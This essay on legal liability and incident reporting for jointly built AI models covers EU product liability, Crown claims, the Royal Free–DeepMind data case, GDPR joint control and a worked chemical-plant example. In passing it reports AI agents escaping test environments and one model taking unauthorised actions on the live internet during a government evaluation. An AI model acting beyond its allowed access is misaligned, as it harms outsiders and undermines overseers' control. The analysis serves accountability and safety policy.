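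AI incidents can be harder to detect than airliner crashes, because an agent's intrusion can sit unread in a log for months. The experts who advise the Commission warned in October that many AI incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. An AI investigator would therefore need rules requiring developers to keep logs and a saved copy of the model, and it would also need reports of near misses. Companies might use a no-blame body to hide embarrassing facts. Separating factual findings from official conclusions, as aviation does, is a good safeguard against this because an injured person can still obtain the facts.

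Anthropic described its own review as part of a "blameless postmortem culture" and was arranging for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to do another. This was more than the law required. But the company decided when to investigate and what to release, and in a joint project the laboratory could give a different account based on the same logs.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals differ in design and sometimes have conflicting goals. The main conflict is between punishment, which requires names and evidence, and learning, which requires people to admit mistakes early. The example of aviation suggests using two channels: a compulsory one for serious harm, with penalties for failing to report, and a protected one for near misses. The laboratory escape would go through the protected channel unless the copied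 files turned out to matter.

In November, members of both parties in Congress proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. The United States set up a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022 after an executive order. It published a severe report on Microsoft's security in 2024, but it had no power to demand evidence. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A board that might have to criticise a federal laboratory would need a statute, fixed terms for its members and the power to compel both partners to hand over their logs.

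## Liability of public bodies and companies in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so people injured in Europe by a jointly developed model will mainly rely on the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed the date from 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

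### Liability without fault

The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the European statute, software counts as a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. OpenAI is still contesting in American courts whether software is a product.

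EU product liability law still does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper who had followed its mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on her foot for two to five hours, instead of minutes. The ruling resembles the American one on the mushroom encyclopedia, and a developer could use it to argue that a model's wrong answer is only information. But in the recitals, the explanations before the articles, the EU counts AI developers as manufacturers and recognises that software can cause damage when it runs. A court could reasonably treat a wrong answer as a fault in the software.

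Only individuals, not organisations, can claim under the directive. They can recover losses from death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. A university could not claim if an agent wiped its simulation files. The directive also doesn't cover privacy breaches, discrimination or purely financial losses.

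The rules on evidence may help claimants most. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

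These disclosure rules cover only evidence that the defendant has. If a company trained the model but a laboratory kept the test logs, it is safer for a claimant to sue both. A claimant who sues only the company may not get the logs, because national law decides what courts can demand from anyone who is not a party to the case.

Suing both also makes the claimant more likely to be paid in full, because liability is joint and several. Suppose a court finds a start-up and a university liable for a student's burns and awards €600,000. If the start-up is bankrupt, the university must pay the full amount, and it will probably recover little of the start-up's share. No contract or national law can cap what the student receives. A liability cap in a DESCA consortium agreement affects only how the partners later divide the loss.

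### Public universities and agencies

Public bodies have no general exemption. A manufacturer is any person or organisation that develops a product, has one designed or made, or puts its name on one. The product must reach the market or enter service through a commercial activity, but "commercial activity" has a broad meaning in European law.

In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice considered the case of a Danish patient whose donor kidney was ruined before the transplant when hospital staff flushed it with a defective fluid made by another public hospital. The county that owned both hospitals argued that it had no economic purpose, since taxpayers funded the treatment and the patient paid nothing. The Court rejected this argument. The new directive's recitals take the same approach to products made for publicly funded services, so a health ministry that commissions a diagnostic model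 for hospitals that treat patients for free could be liable for a patient's injury.

A university that helps to train a model may have a better defence if a company releases the model. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The university could argue that it only did research and that the company alone supplied the model. That argument would be harder to make if the university's name was on the release.

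The injured person could reply that the university supplied a defective component, since a component can be intangible and might include training data. The university would answer that data is information and not a product. The text supports both arguments. Even if the data is a component, its maker isn't liable for a defect that comes from the main manufacturer's design or instructions. A laboratory that supplied raw logs at the company's request, expecting the company to clean them, would have a good defence.

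Retraining can make a public body liable as well. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. This test is better for safety than the AI Act's guideline on computing power, because a little retraining can make a model much more dangerous.

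### Free and open-source release

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Releases by non-profit organisations normally qualify. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A company that gives away model weights to attract customers for its hosting service probably can't use the exclusion, because the release is part of its business.

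If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects. A patient injured by a medical device could therefore sue the device's maker even if the fault came from a university's free model. But a student who downloads the same model and is harmed by following its instructions may have no one to sue under the directive.

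This trade-off is reasonable for ordinary open-source code, since few academics would publish anything if every download exposed them to unlimited liability. It suits joint AI projects less well. If a company and a university release a free model together, the company's business interest might make the whole release commercial, and the university could lose an exemption it would have had alone. It is also unclear whether a model counts as open source if its developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data, because the recitals describe software whose source code is open and that anyone may change and redistribute.

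### Defects that the law requires

A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. This resembles the American government contractor defence but is much narrower. According to the European Union's recitals, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. A company that merely met a legal minimum usually can't show this, because it could have made a safer product.

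Suppose a European ministry had commissioned the laboratory model in the earlier Army example, which continued a reaction without waiting for confirmation. The company could not rely on the ministry's approval as it might in the United States. It chose to sign the contract, and a contract term is not normally the kind of legal requirement that provides a defence. The company would have a defence if a regulation required every such model to behave that way. It is less clear whether a binding order to one company, such as an emergency decree, would provide one.

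The European rule gives the injured person a better chance of compensation, but it can be hard on a company that objected to the ministry's design. The company can negotiate an indemnity, or claim a contribution if the ministry is also liable.

### Late national laws

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since published its law, on 27 October, while Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee has backed a law that would start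 on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

National laws will also differ in some details. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, but Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. This exclusion could matter a great deal for a model whose dangerous behaviour nobody foresaw.

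If an EU country misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law, a person can often still enforce it against a public body if it is sufficiently clear, but not against a private company. An injured Austrian might therefore be able to use the new rules against a public university but not against the company that trained the model with the university.

That person might also sue the state for the delay under the Francovich rule. Andrea Francovich was an Italian worker whose employer hadn't paid him in full, and Italy had failed to set up the wage guarantee that a directive required for employees of insolvent companies. In 1991 the Court of Justice held that a state must compensate people for losses caused by its breach of EU law. Later cases require that the rule was meant to give individuals rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious and that it directly caused the loss.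 Missing a directive's deadline altogether counts as sufficiently serious. Suing a state over its regulator's failure to enforce AI safety rules would be much harder. In 2022 the Court held that EU air quality limits didn't give a Paris resident a right to compensation for illness, and a court could similarly decide that AI safety rules protect the public in general rather than giving individuals rights.

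### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive gives victims little help when an agent escapes during a test, because the model may not yet have reached the market or entered service. A victim would usually have to bring a negligence claim under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The claimant would normally still have had to prove the fault. The Commission thought the rules might also apply to claims against the state.

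In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not foresee an agreement. Technology companies had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough, and the Commission was trying to reduce regulation. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected.

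The escape of AI agents over the summer has revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new approach. But *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist groups are divided over bringing the rules back. A Green member told colleagues, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is fair, but the Product Liability Directive already treats a commercially released AI product much like the charger. The better case for another law rests on harm during testing and on losses that the directive excludes.

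### Claims against the Crown

Britain ended *Francovich* claims over new events after it left the EU, so a claim against central government now rests mainly on ordinary injury law and the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. Before that Act, nobody could sue the Crown, the legal name for central government, for a civil wrong. The Act makes the Crown liable, much like a private adult, for wrongs its employees and agents commit. It contains no general equivalent of the American discretionary function exception, but courts are reluctant to find negligence in policy choices. They also distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. If a tester at the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, carelessly releases a dangerous file, an injured person may have a claim against the Crown. If the tester merely overlooks a danger in a company's model, the claim will probably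 fail unless the Institute took on responsibility for protecting the injured person. Universities and hospital trusts are generally not part of the Crown, and people can sue them in the ordinary way.

The new product liability rules don't apply in Great Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old directive there, and it is uncertain how far standalone software counts as a product. Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out. A person injured by a downloaded model could therefore have a stronger claim in Northern Ireland than in Great Britain.

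### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Neither version of product liability helps much when the harm is a misuse of records, as it was in Britain's best-known dispute involving a public body and an AI company.

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the previous year. DeepMind was developing Streams, a phone app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill within days. Streams applied a fixed NHS formula to blood tests and wasn't a trained AI model. To test it, the trust gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients. In April 2016 *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the transfer and reported that the records could show HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions.

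The trust argued that patients had implicitly consented because the Streams app was for their direct care. Implied consent does cover a doctor sending a patient's blood sample to a laboratory, but most of the 1.6 million patients weren't being treated for kidney injury, and DeepMind received their records while the app was still being tested. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the health service on confidentiality, concluded that direct care was not an appropriate legal basis for the transfer.

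In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998 by not telling patients enough about what it was doing and not showing why testing required so many records. The regulator did not fine the trust, which signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. Doctors could keep using Streams.

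The regulator held only the trust responsible because the trust was the data controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. It classed DeepMind as a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions, and processors had almost no direct duties under the 1998 Act. DeepMind publicly admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data. In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), Julia Powles and Hal Hodson questioned whether a company with so much influence over the project was only a processor.

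The decision at least made clear who had to put things right. A hospital can't excuse itself by pointing to a more expert partner, and this one had a duty to its patients that DeepMind didn't have. But DeepMind understood the software better and had helped shape the project, and the law gave it little reason to ask whether it needed 1.6 million records.

#### The patients' claim

A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind, but not the trust, on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had transferred. He first brought a data protection claim, but dropped it after the UK Supreme Court blocked a similar mass claim against Google in 2021. He then sued again for misuse of private information.

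English law lets one person represent a group without each member's permission, but only if all of them have the same interest in the claim. Prismall's lawyers therefore couldn't use the contents of any individual's records and had to rely on facts that all 1.6 million people shared. In effect, they had to argue the case of the patient with the weakest claim, such as someone who had visited hospital once about something trivial or had already spoken publicly about their illness. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in December 2024 because it couldn't say that every member of the group had a realistic claim.

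The courts didn't decide that DeepMind had acted lawfully. A patient whose file recorded an abortion could have had a much stronger case by suing alone, but the legal costs would probably have exceeded any damages. Someone harmed by a jointly trained model could face the same difficulty if the developers had wronged many people slightly and in different ways.

### Joint controllers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced older rules in 2018, and Britain has largely kept it. It gives processors, which handle personal data on behalf of others, duties of their own. Under Article 26, organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers. They must agree who does what, including who informs people and answers their requests, and make the essence of the agreement available to those people. A person can exercise data protection rights against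 any of the controllers, whatever they agreed.

Under Article 82, if several controllers or processors are involved in the same unlawful processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for the full compensation and can recover the others' shares afterwards. A party is exempt if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. A processor is liable only if it broke one of its own duties or departed from the controller's lawful instructions.

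Suppose a hospital and a company decide together to train a model on scans. The hospital agrees to inform patients, and the company agrees to secure the data. The company then leaves the scans on an open server, and a patient suffers damage worth €10,000. The patient can sue the hospital for the full sum if the hospital shares responsibility, perhaps because it never checked the company's security. If a court puts the hospital's share at 20 per cent, the hospital can recover €8,000 from the company. If the company later uses the scans for a product that the hospital knew nothing about, the hospital normally isn't a joint controller for that use.

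A Lithuanian case shows how courts apply the test to a public body. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the country's public health centre asked a company to develop an app for people in quarantine. The app went online and collected data from several thousand users, but the centre never bought it because the funding fell through. The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the centre could be a controller if it had actually influenced the purposes and means of the processing, even though it had handled no data itself and had no formal agreement with the company about joint control. The Court also held that testing an app with real personal data counts as processing, so data protection law, unlike the AI Act, has no general exemption for work before release.

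#### A pattern for safety duties

Three features of these rules would work well for the safety of jointly built models. First, responsibility depends on actual influence, so an agency that sets a model's purpose and chooses its tests couldn't avoid responsibility by leaving its name off the release, as it might under the AI Act's definition of a provider. Second, the partners would have to divide the work in advance. Third, an injured person wouldn't need to know how they had divided it.

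But joint control applies to each use of data separately, while a dangerous model can result from decisions that different parties made years apart. A laboratory that supplied a hazardous dataset and then left the project might have no say in later training. A safety rule would need to make such a supplier responsible for hazards it knew about or should have checked for, even without joint control.

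Another weakness is that Article 26 lets the partners divide their duties without ensuring that each can do its part. A hospital could accept responsibility for testing a model that only the company's engineers understand. The GDPR's reporting rules have the same gap as the AI incident rules. A processor must tell the controller about a data breach without undue delay, and a controller must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, but no express rule requires one joint controller to warn another.

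The GDPR also has the advantage of imposing fairly specific duties, such as having a legal basis for processing data and keeping it secure. Joint liability for AI safety would achieve much less if the law didn't first specify which dangers someone had to test for and when a release had to stop. Even with specific duties, partners can disagree about their roles. In Lithuania, the app's privacy notice named both the centre and the company as controllers, but when the regulator investigated, each argued that the other was responsible.

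## Failures that no party owns, and ways to assign them

Suppose a federal agency and a company build an open-weight model to help engineers run chemical plants. The operator of a national laboratory contributes thirty years of reactor logs, but its staff have labelled Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius in one batch. The company overlooks the mistake when it cleans the data. Agency officials test the model but don't ask it about that kind of reactor, and the company publishes the weights. A year later, an engineer at a plant asks for the highest safe temperature for a reaction. The model answers 176°C, but the correct answer is 80°C (176°F). The engineer doesn't check the manual, a vessel bursts, and the fire causes $100 million of damage to neighbouring homes and businesses.

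The neighbours sue, and a jury finds that all four organisations were careless. It puts 40 per cent of the fault on the company, 35 per cent on the agency, 10 per cent on the laboratory operator and 15 per cent on the plant.

### What the neighbours recover

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The whole loss is property damage, and the neighbours did nothing wrong.
- Nobody can divide the damage by cause, for instance by showing which houses burned because of the agency's mistake.
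- The discretionary function exception protects the agency, because its officials chose which reactors to test on a limited budget.
- The jury can assign fault to the agency even though the agency is immune, and nobody else takes over its share.
- The laboratory operator and the plant can pay and have no defence.
- Nobody settles, and legal costs don't count.

| Rule (amounts in millions of dollars) | Company | Agency | Laboratory operator | Plant | Neighbours recover |
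|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share | 40 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 65 |
| Joint and several liability, and the neighbours collect from a solvent, unprotected company | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Each pays only its share, and the contractor defence protects the company | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

Under joint and several liability, the company pays first and then pursues the others. It can recover $10 million from the laboratory operator and $15 million from the plant, but the agency's immunity blocks the company's claim as well as the neighbours'. The company would bear $75 million, its own share plus the agency's. Some states, including Illinois, instead divide an uncollectable share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The company would then bear 40/65 of the loss, or about $61.5 million.

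The $25 million result is the least likely. After *Boyle* and *Hencely*, the company would need to show that the government approved or directed the behaviour that caused the fire, and these officials never considered the reactor. If they had ordered the dangerous setting, a jury would probably have assigned the agency more than 35 per cent of the fault.

The result also depends on the state. *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States*, published by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer in 2018 and updated in June 2026, lists seven states with full joint and several liability and 14 where each defendant pays only its share. The other 29 have mixed rules. Many of them make a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, most commonly 50 or 51 per cent, which a company 40 per cent at fault would not meet. California, by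 contrast, keeps joint liability for economic losses such as property damage.

Joint liability could also make taxpayers pay for the agency's mistake, even though the agency is immune from being sued. In a state with full joint liability, the neighbours could demand all $100 million from the laboratory operator, although it was only 10 per cent at fault. If the operator's contract resembles Berkeley Lab's, the Department of Energy would normally reimburse it with public money.

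#### If the agency's share moves to the others

Now change one assumption, that nobody else takes over the agency's share. Under Utah Code's *Comparative negligence*, no defendant pays more than its proportion of the fault. But Utah Code's *Separate special verdicts on total damages and proportion of fault* (2008) reassigns the fault of immune parties to everyone else if their combined share is below 40 per cent. The agency's 35 per cent would qualify, so a court would divide the loss among the other three:

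- company: 40 ÷ 65 × $100 million = $61.5 million
- laboratory operator: 10 ÷ 65 × $100 million = $15.4 million
- plant: 15 ÷ 65 × $100 million = $23.1 million

The neighbours would recover everything even without joint liability. But if the jury had put 40 per cent on the agency and 35 per cent on the company, the agency's share would not be reallocated and the neighbours would recover only $60 million. That difference of five percentage points would cost them $40 million. Utah doesn't allow the judge to tell the jury how the reallocation works. Utah's definition of an immune person also seems to be written for employers and the state's own public bodies, so a court would first have to decide whether it covers a federal agency.

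Juries may not divide fault very consistently when a computer gave the bad advice. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents involving generative AI. Each judged two accidents, and 36 per cent put some of the fault on the AI system itself in at least one of them. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again. In 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the AI's user instead of the company that deployed it. Allowing for participants who had simply scaled everyone's share up in proportion, the figure was 27 per cent.

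None of the invented accidents involved a government agency, and the participants decided alone, without discussing the case as a real jury would. But jurors in the plant case could easily shift blame from the model to the engineer who trusted it. If each party paid only for its own share of the fault and the plant went bankrupt, the neighbours would lose the compensation for any share the jury had shifted to the plant.

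### Why no party sees the whole failure

Each organisation in the plant case knew something that another needed. The laboratory's staff could have recognised readings from an old Fahrenheit instrument, the agency knew which reactors it hadn't tested, and only the plant knew which reactor it was running. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one organisation can see. An organisation usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those organisations deal with, but little beyond that. Risk assessments often fail as a result, because they require knowing both how developers made a system and how customers will use it, and often nobody knows both.

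Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about AI that companies rent out over the internet. A company that publishes open weights sees even less, because it may not know the plant exists. But unlike most companies in a supply chain, partners in a joint project can write into their contract a right to inspect each other's work.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three more reasons why a danger can escape notice: companies probably keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial confidentiality, an organisation may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when separate components interact. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that few studies document the actual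 relationships between the organisations in these chains.

Payment to victims seems rare. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found compensation in 65 recorded AI incidents, about 6 per cent of those it examined, and AI companies provided it in 53 of them. The 6 per cent figure doesn't measure how often valid claims succeed, because some incidents caused no loss that money could repair, and private settlements may not appear in public records.

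The table below applies the four duties to the plant case under American law. It also includes a consortium and a stranger who changes the weights, two parties that could appear in a slightly different case.

| Party | Prevent harm | Report it to an authority | Pay for it | Answer for it in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Only if a specific rule requires the test | Gap: no general duty for AI failures | Gap: immune for policy choices | Yes, to Congress and auditors |
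| Company | Ordinary care, but no AI-law testing duty | Gap: the model is below the thresholds | Yes, unless bankrupt or protected by the contractor defence | Gap: no standing duty |
| Laboratory operator | Ordinary care and its federal contract | To the Department of Energy, if managers consider the event significant | Yes, often with federal money | Mainly through the Department |
| Plant | Ordinary care and industrial safety rules | The chemical accident, but not the model's wrong answer | Yes, up to its assets and insurance | To its regulators |
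| Consortium without legal personality | Gap: only members can owe the duty | Gap: only members can owe the duty | Gap: it owns nothing | Its coordinator, if anyone |
| Stranger who alters the weights | Ordinary care | Gap: no duty at this size | Only if victims can find the stranger and collect | Gap: no duty |

The plant may have to tell the authorities about the fire within hours. But AI law doesn't require the plant to tell the company or the agency that the model gave the wrong temperature, so another plant could ask the same question the next morning and get the same wrong answer.

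### An immune agency and a shielded company

When the law protects both of the model's main developers, the neighbours recover only $25 million. This gap is an inference from legal texts and older cases about helicopters, vaccines and dikes. No court seems to have applied both protections to the same AI accident.

A compensation fund could pay victims who can't recover their losses from anyone else. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) suggests the American vaccine injury fund as a model. A tax on each dose finances that fund, and about 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the neighbours without years of argument over the logs.

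A tax per copy wouldn't work for open weights, because nobody can count the copies. Congress could instead take a small percentage of each joint project's budget. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, so one per cent would raise over $50 million. That would cover the agency's $35 million share of the plant loss, but not the $75 million shortfall if the company is protected too.

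A fund could make everyone less careful. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance can have this effect unless liability also depends on how well people constrained and checked the system. To counter this, the fund could charge more to projects with weak testing and reclaim money from any careless party that the law doesn't protect. An agency with legal immunity would still have little to fear, so its contribution should come from its own budget and rise after an accident.

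*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also raises a fairness objection, questioning whether public money should cover private technological risks that don't clearly produce a public good. That is a good reason to refuse AI companies a general subsidy, but a weaker objection to covering harm from a model that an agency commissioned for public research and failed to test. Without a fund, the neighbours are already subsidising the project without having agreed to it.

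The industry could instead cover the company's part of the shortfall. Trout and colleagues describe a residual liability system in which, if catastrophic losses bankrupt the responsible company, the rest of the industry pays the remainder. This would protect taxpayers, but rivals would pay for a government project they had no part in.

### A consortium with no legal personality

If twenty European organisations had built the model under a contract among themselves, the neighbours would have to work out which members to sue. During training, each member might also leave a known problem for the others to deal with.

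The partners could name a lead developer, but that developer would also need enough control over the system to carry out its duties. Most proposed rules on algorithms assume that somebody has such control, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the EU's draft AI Act for putting duties on organisations that could not carry them out, which might encourage those organisations to pretend they had complied.

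A lead developer would need at least the power to inspect any partner's data, see every test result, stop a training run and refuse a release. The partners should also agree to share the cost of stopping a run. If an idle computing centre costs €200,000 a day, a five-day pause costs €1 million, and a university that has to pay this alone will be reluctant to order one.

Many organisations would refuse the job. The lead developer would become the obvious target for blame, and a university that is good at language research may be a poor judge of reactor data. The other partners might also assume that safety was no longer their responsibility. The partners can reduce these problems by paying for outside experts, promising to cover the lead developer's losses from other partners' mistakes, and keeping every partner liable for its own work. A public funder could make these terms a condition of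 the grant, so that no partner could avoid them by waiting for another to volunteer.

The evidence for this gap comes mostly from legal texts. The closest real case is the Lithuanian quarantine app, whose makers blamed each other. That dispute was about personal data and involved only two partners, but in a larger group each partner would have more others to blame.

### A model below every threshold

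A chemical plant model no larger than the assumed size of Genesis-Science-1 would fall below the American and European thresholds, so the AI safety laws wouldn't require anyone to test it for dangerous advice. This gap is inferred from the wording of the laws and an estimate of computing power, and no known accident has exposed it.

A rule could require a party outside the project to approve the release. Whether the rule applies could depend on the model's use and training data, for example, whether it will control hazardous equipment or was trained on restricted laboratory records. The reviewer might come from an independent testing organisation or a national laboratory with no part in the project. The best time for an outside check is just before release, while the partners can still withhold the weights.

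But a short review could easily miss the fault. Suppose the mislabelled logs affect one answer in 500. A reviewer who asks 100 random questions has this chance of seeing at least one wrong answer:

1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

The reviewer would need to ask roughly 1,500 questions, and know the right answer to each, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the problem. A reviewer who instead asks how the company checked the units in contributed data might find it in an afternoon. The review should therefore examine the partners' own checks as well as the model's answers.

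Scientists might reasonably object that this would delay hundreds of harmless projects, and that the reviewer would eventually approve everything it received. Narrowing the duty and setting a fixed deadline would prevent much of the delay. For example, the reviewer would have to approve a model that recommends reactor temperatures, but not one that classifies galaxies. To discourage careless approvals, the rules could require the reviewer to publish its reasons and the questions it didn't examine.

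The approval also shouldn't protect the company from liability. If the reviewer worked for the government, the company might argue that the contractor defence applied because the United States had approved the model's behaviour. Congress could prevent this by stating that approval to release a model doesn't count as approval of its design.

### Weights altered after release

Suppose a consultancy had retrained the model on its own manuals and published the version the plant used. The company would blame the consultancy's changes, and the consultancy would blame the original data.

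An investigator could often settle this by asking both versions the engineer's question 1,000 times. If the original answers 176°C in 300 trials and the altered version in 310, the fault almost certainly predated the consultancy's changes. If the original gives that answer only twice, the retraining is the more likely cause. Open weights let anyone test the original, but somebody must also have kept a copy of the altered version.

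Existing law partly settles who is responsible when the cause of a failure is clear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under the EU's AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Hilbert argues that when someone else removes a developer's safeguards, the developer should bear less responsibility and those who deploy or use the altered model should bear more. A gap remains if nobody can separate the causes or if the consultancy has disappeared. People often alter open models, but no court seems to have divided a loss this way, so the legal gap is still an inference.

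Joint and several liability would make the remaining defendants, rather than the people harmed, bear the loss when a responsible party is missing or bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues propose it for cases where two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause harm that can't be divided among them. Nevada and Oregon generally make each defendant pay only its own share, but keep joint liability for some kinds of toxic pollution. For open models, a law would also need to name developers, since a company that only publishes weights could argue that it neither deployed nor used the model.

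The rule can be harsh. The laboratory operator was 10 per cent at fault but could owe the full $100 million, and a small developer facing that prospect might stop publishing its weights. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal could slow smaller companies, but think that stronger incentives for safety justify this, a judgement their experiment didn't test. The experiment tested whether jurors would change their findings once they knew how a rule would affect the money, for example by inventing a little fault so that a rich defendant would have to pay. This rarely happened. After participants learned one of four such rules, only 10 of 258 judgements crossed the threshold that mattered.

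Superfund, the American law on polluted land, offers a fairer version. A polluter is generally liable for the whole cleanup unless it can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. In 2009, the U.S. Supreme Court let two railway companies pay only 9 per cent of one cleanup, partly because they had owned a small part of the site. A developer could use the 1,000-question comparison as its basis for dividing the harm, so it would have a good reason to keep the necessary records.

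Joint liability wouldn't fix a fault in a model that people are still using. The Department of Energy expects that laboratories may want to preserve a particular version of an open model for years. This is useful for repeating experiments, but some users could keep running a faulty version long after the developers had corrected it.

### Evaluation split between partners

The best evidence for this gap comes from real incidents. The clearest example is a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic accepts that both firms could have found the problem sooner by checking every possible connection before the tests or reading the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents in total, all in evaluations that Irregular had built.

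A government tester has had a similar accident for a different reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet during the Institute's own testing. The model was running without its cyber safeguards, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The case shows that a public body's test of a company's model can affect outsiders, but not that either side was relying on the other.

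Two checks are much better than one only if each tester works as carefully as they would alone. If each independently misses 10 per cent of faults, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If each relaxes because of the other and misses 30 per cent, together they miss 9 per cent, which is hardly better than one careful tester.

A written table of duties would make it harder to assume that someone else has done a check. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends allocating accountability before deployment instead of reconstructing it after an incident. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing it according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. For the plant model, part of the table might look like this:

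| Task | Who does it | Who checks it | Evidence to keep | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the units in contributed logs | Laboratory operator | Company | A signed comparison with the original instruments | Company |
| Test recommended plant settings | Agency | An independent chemical engineer | Questions, answers and reactor types left out | Named agency official |
| Confirm that test machines are offline | Company | Laboratory network staff | A record of attempted connections | Either partner |

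The evidence column matters because a list of names can become a formality. In the plant case, a record of the reactor types left out would have shown the company that nobody had tested this one.

Lawyers may worry that the table will create new gaps, because staff could do only the tasks listed in their row, and a danger that arises from two components working together might not belong to any row. The partners could prevent this by adding a final row that assigns every unlisted danger to the lead developer. They should also state that the table divides work among the partners and doesn't limit what an injured outsider can claim.

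Under a stricter approach, each side plans its work as if it were solely responsible. Anthropic says it is approaching its own fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". If both partners did this, they would duplicate some work, but duplicated tests would have cost far less than a $100 million fire.

### Failures hidden by secrecy

Secrecy could stop the neighbours from learning that the agency never tested the reactor. If the company had marked the test results confidential, a judge could still order their disclosure during a lawsuit, but the neighbours might not know enough to start one. If the laboratory's logs came from a former weapons plant, the government might also invoke the state secrets privilege.

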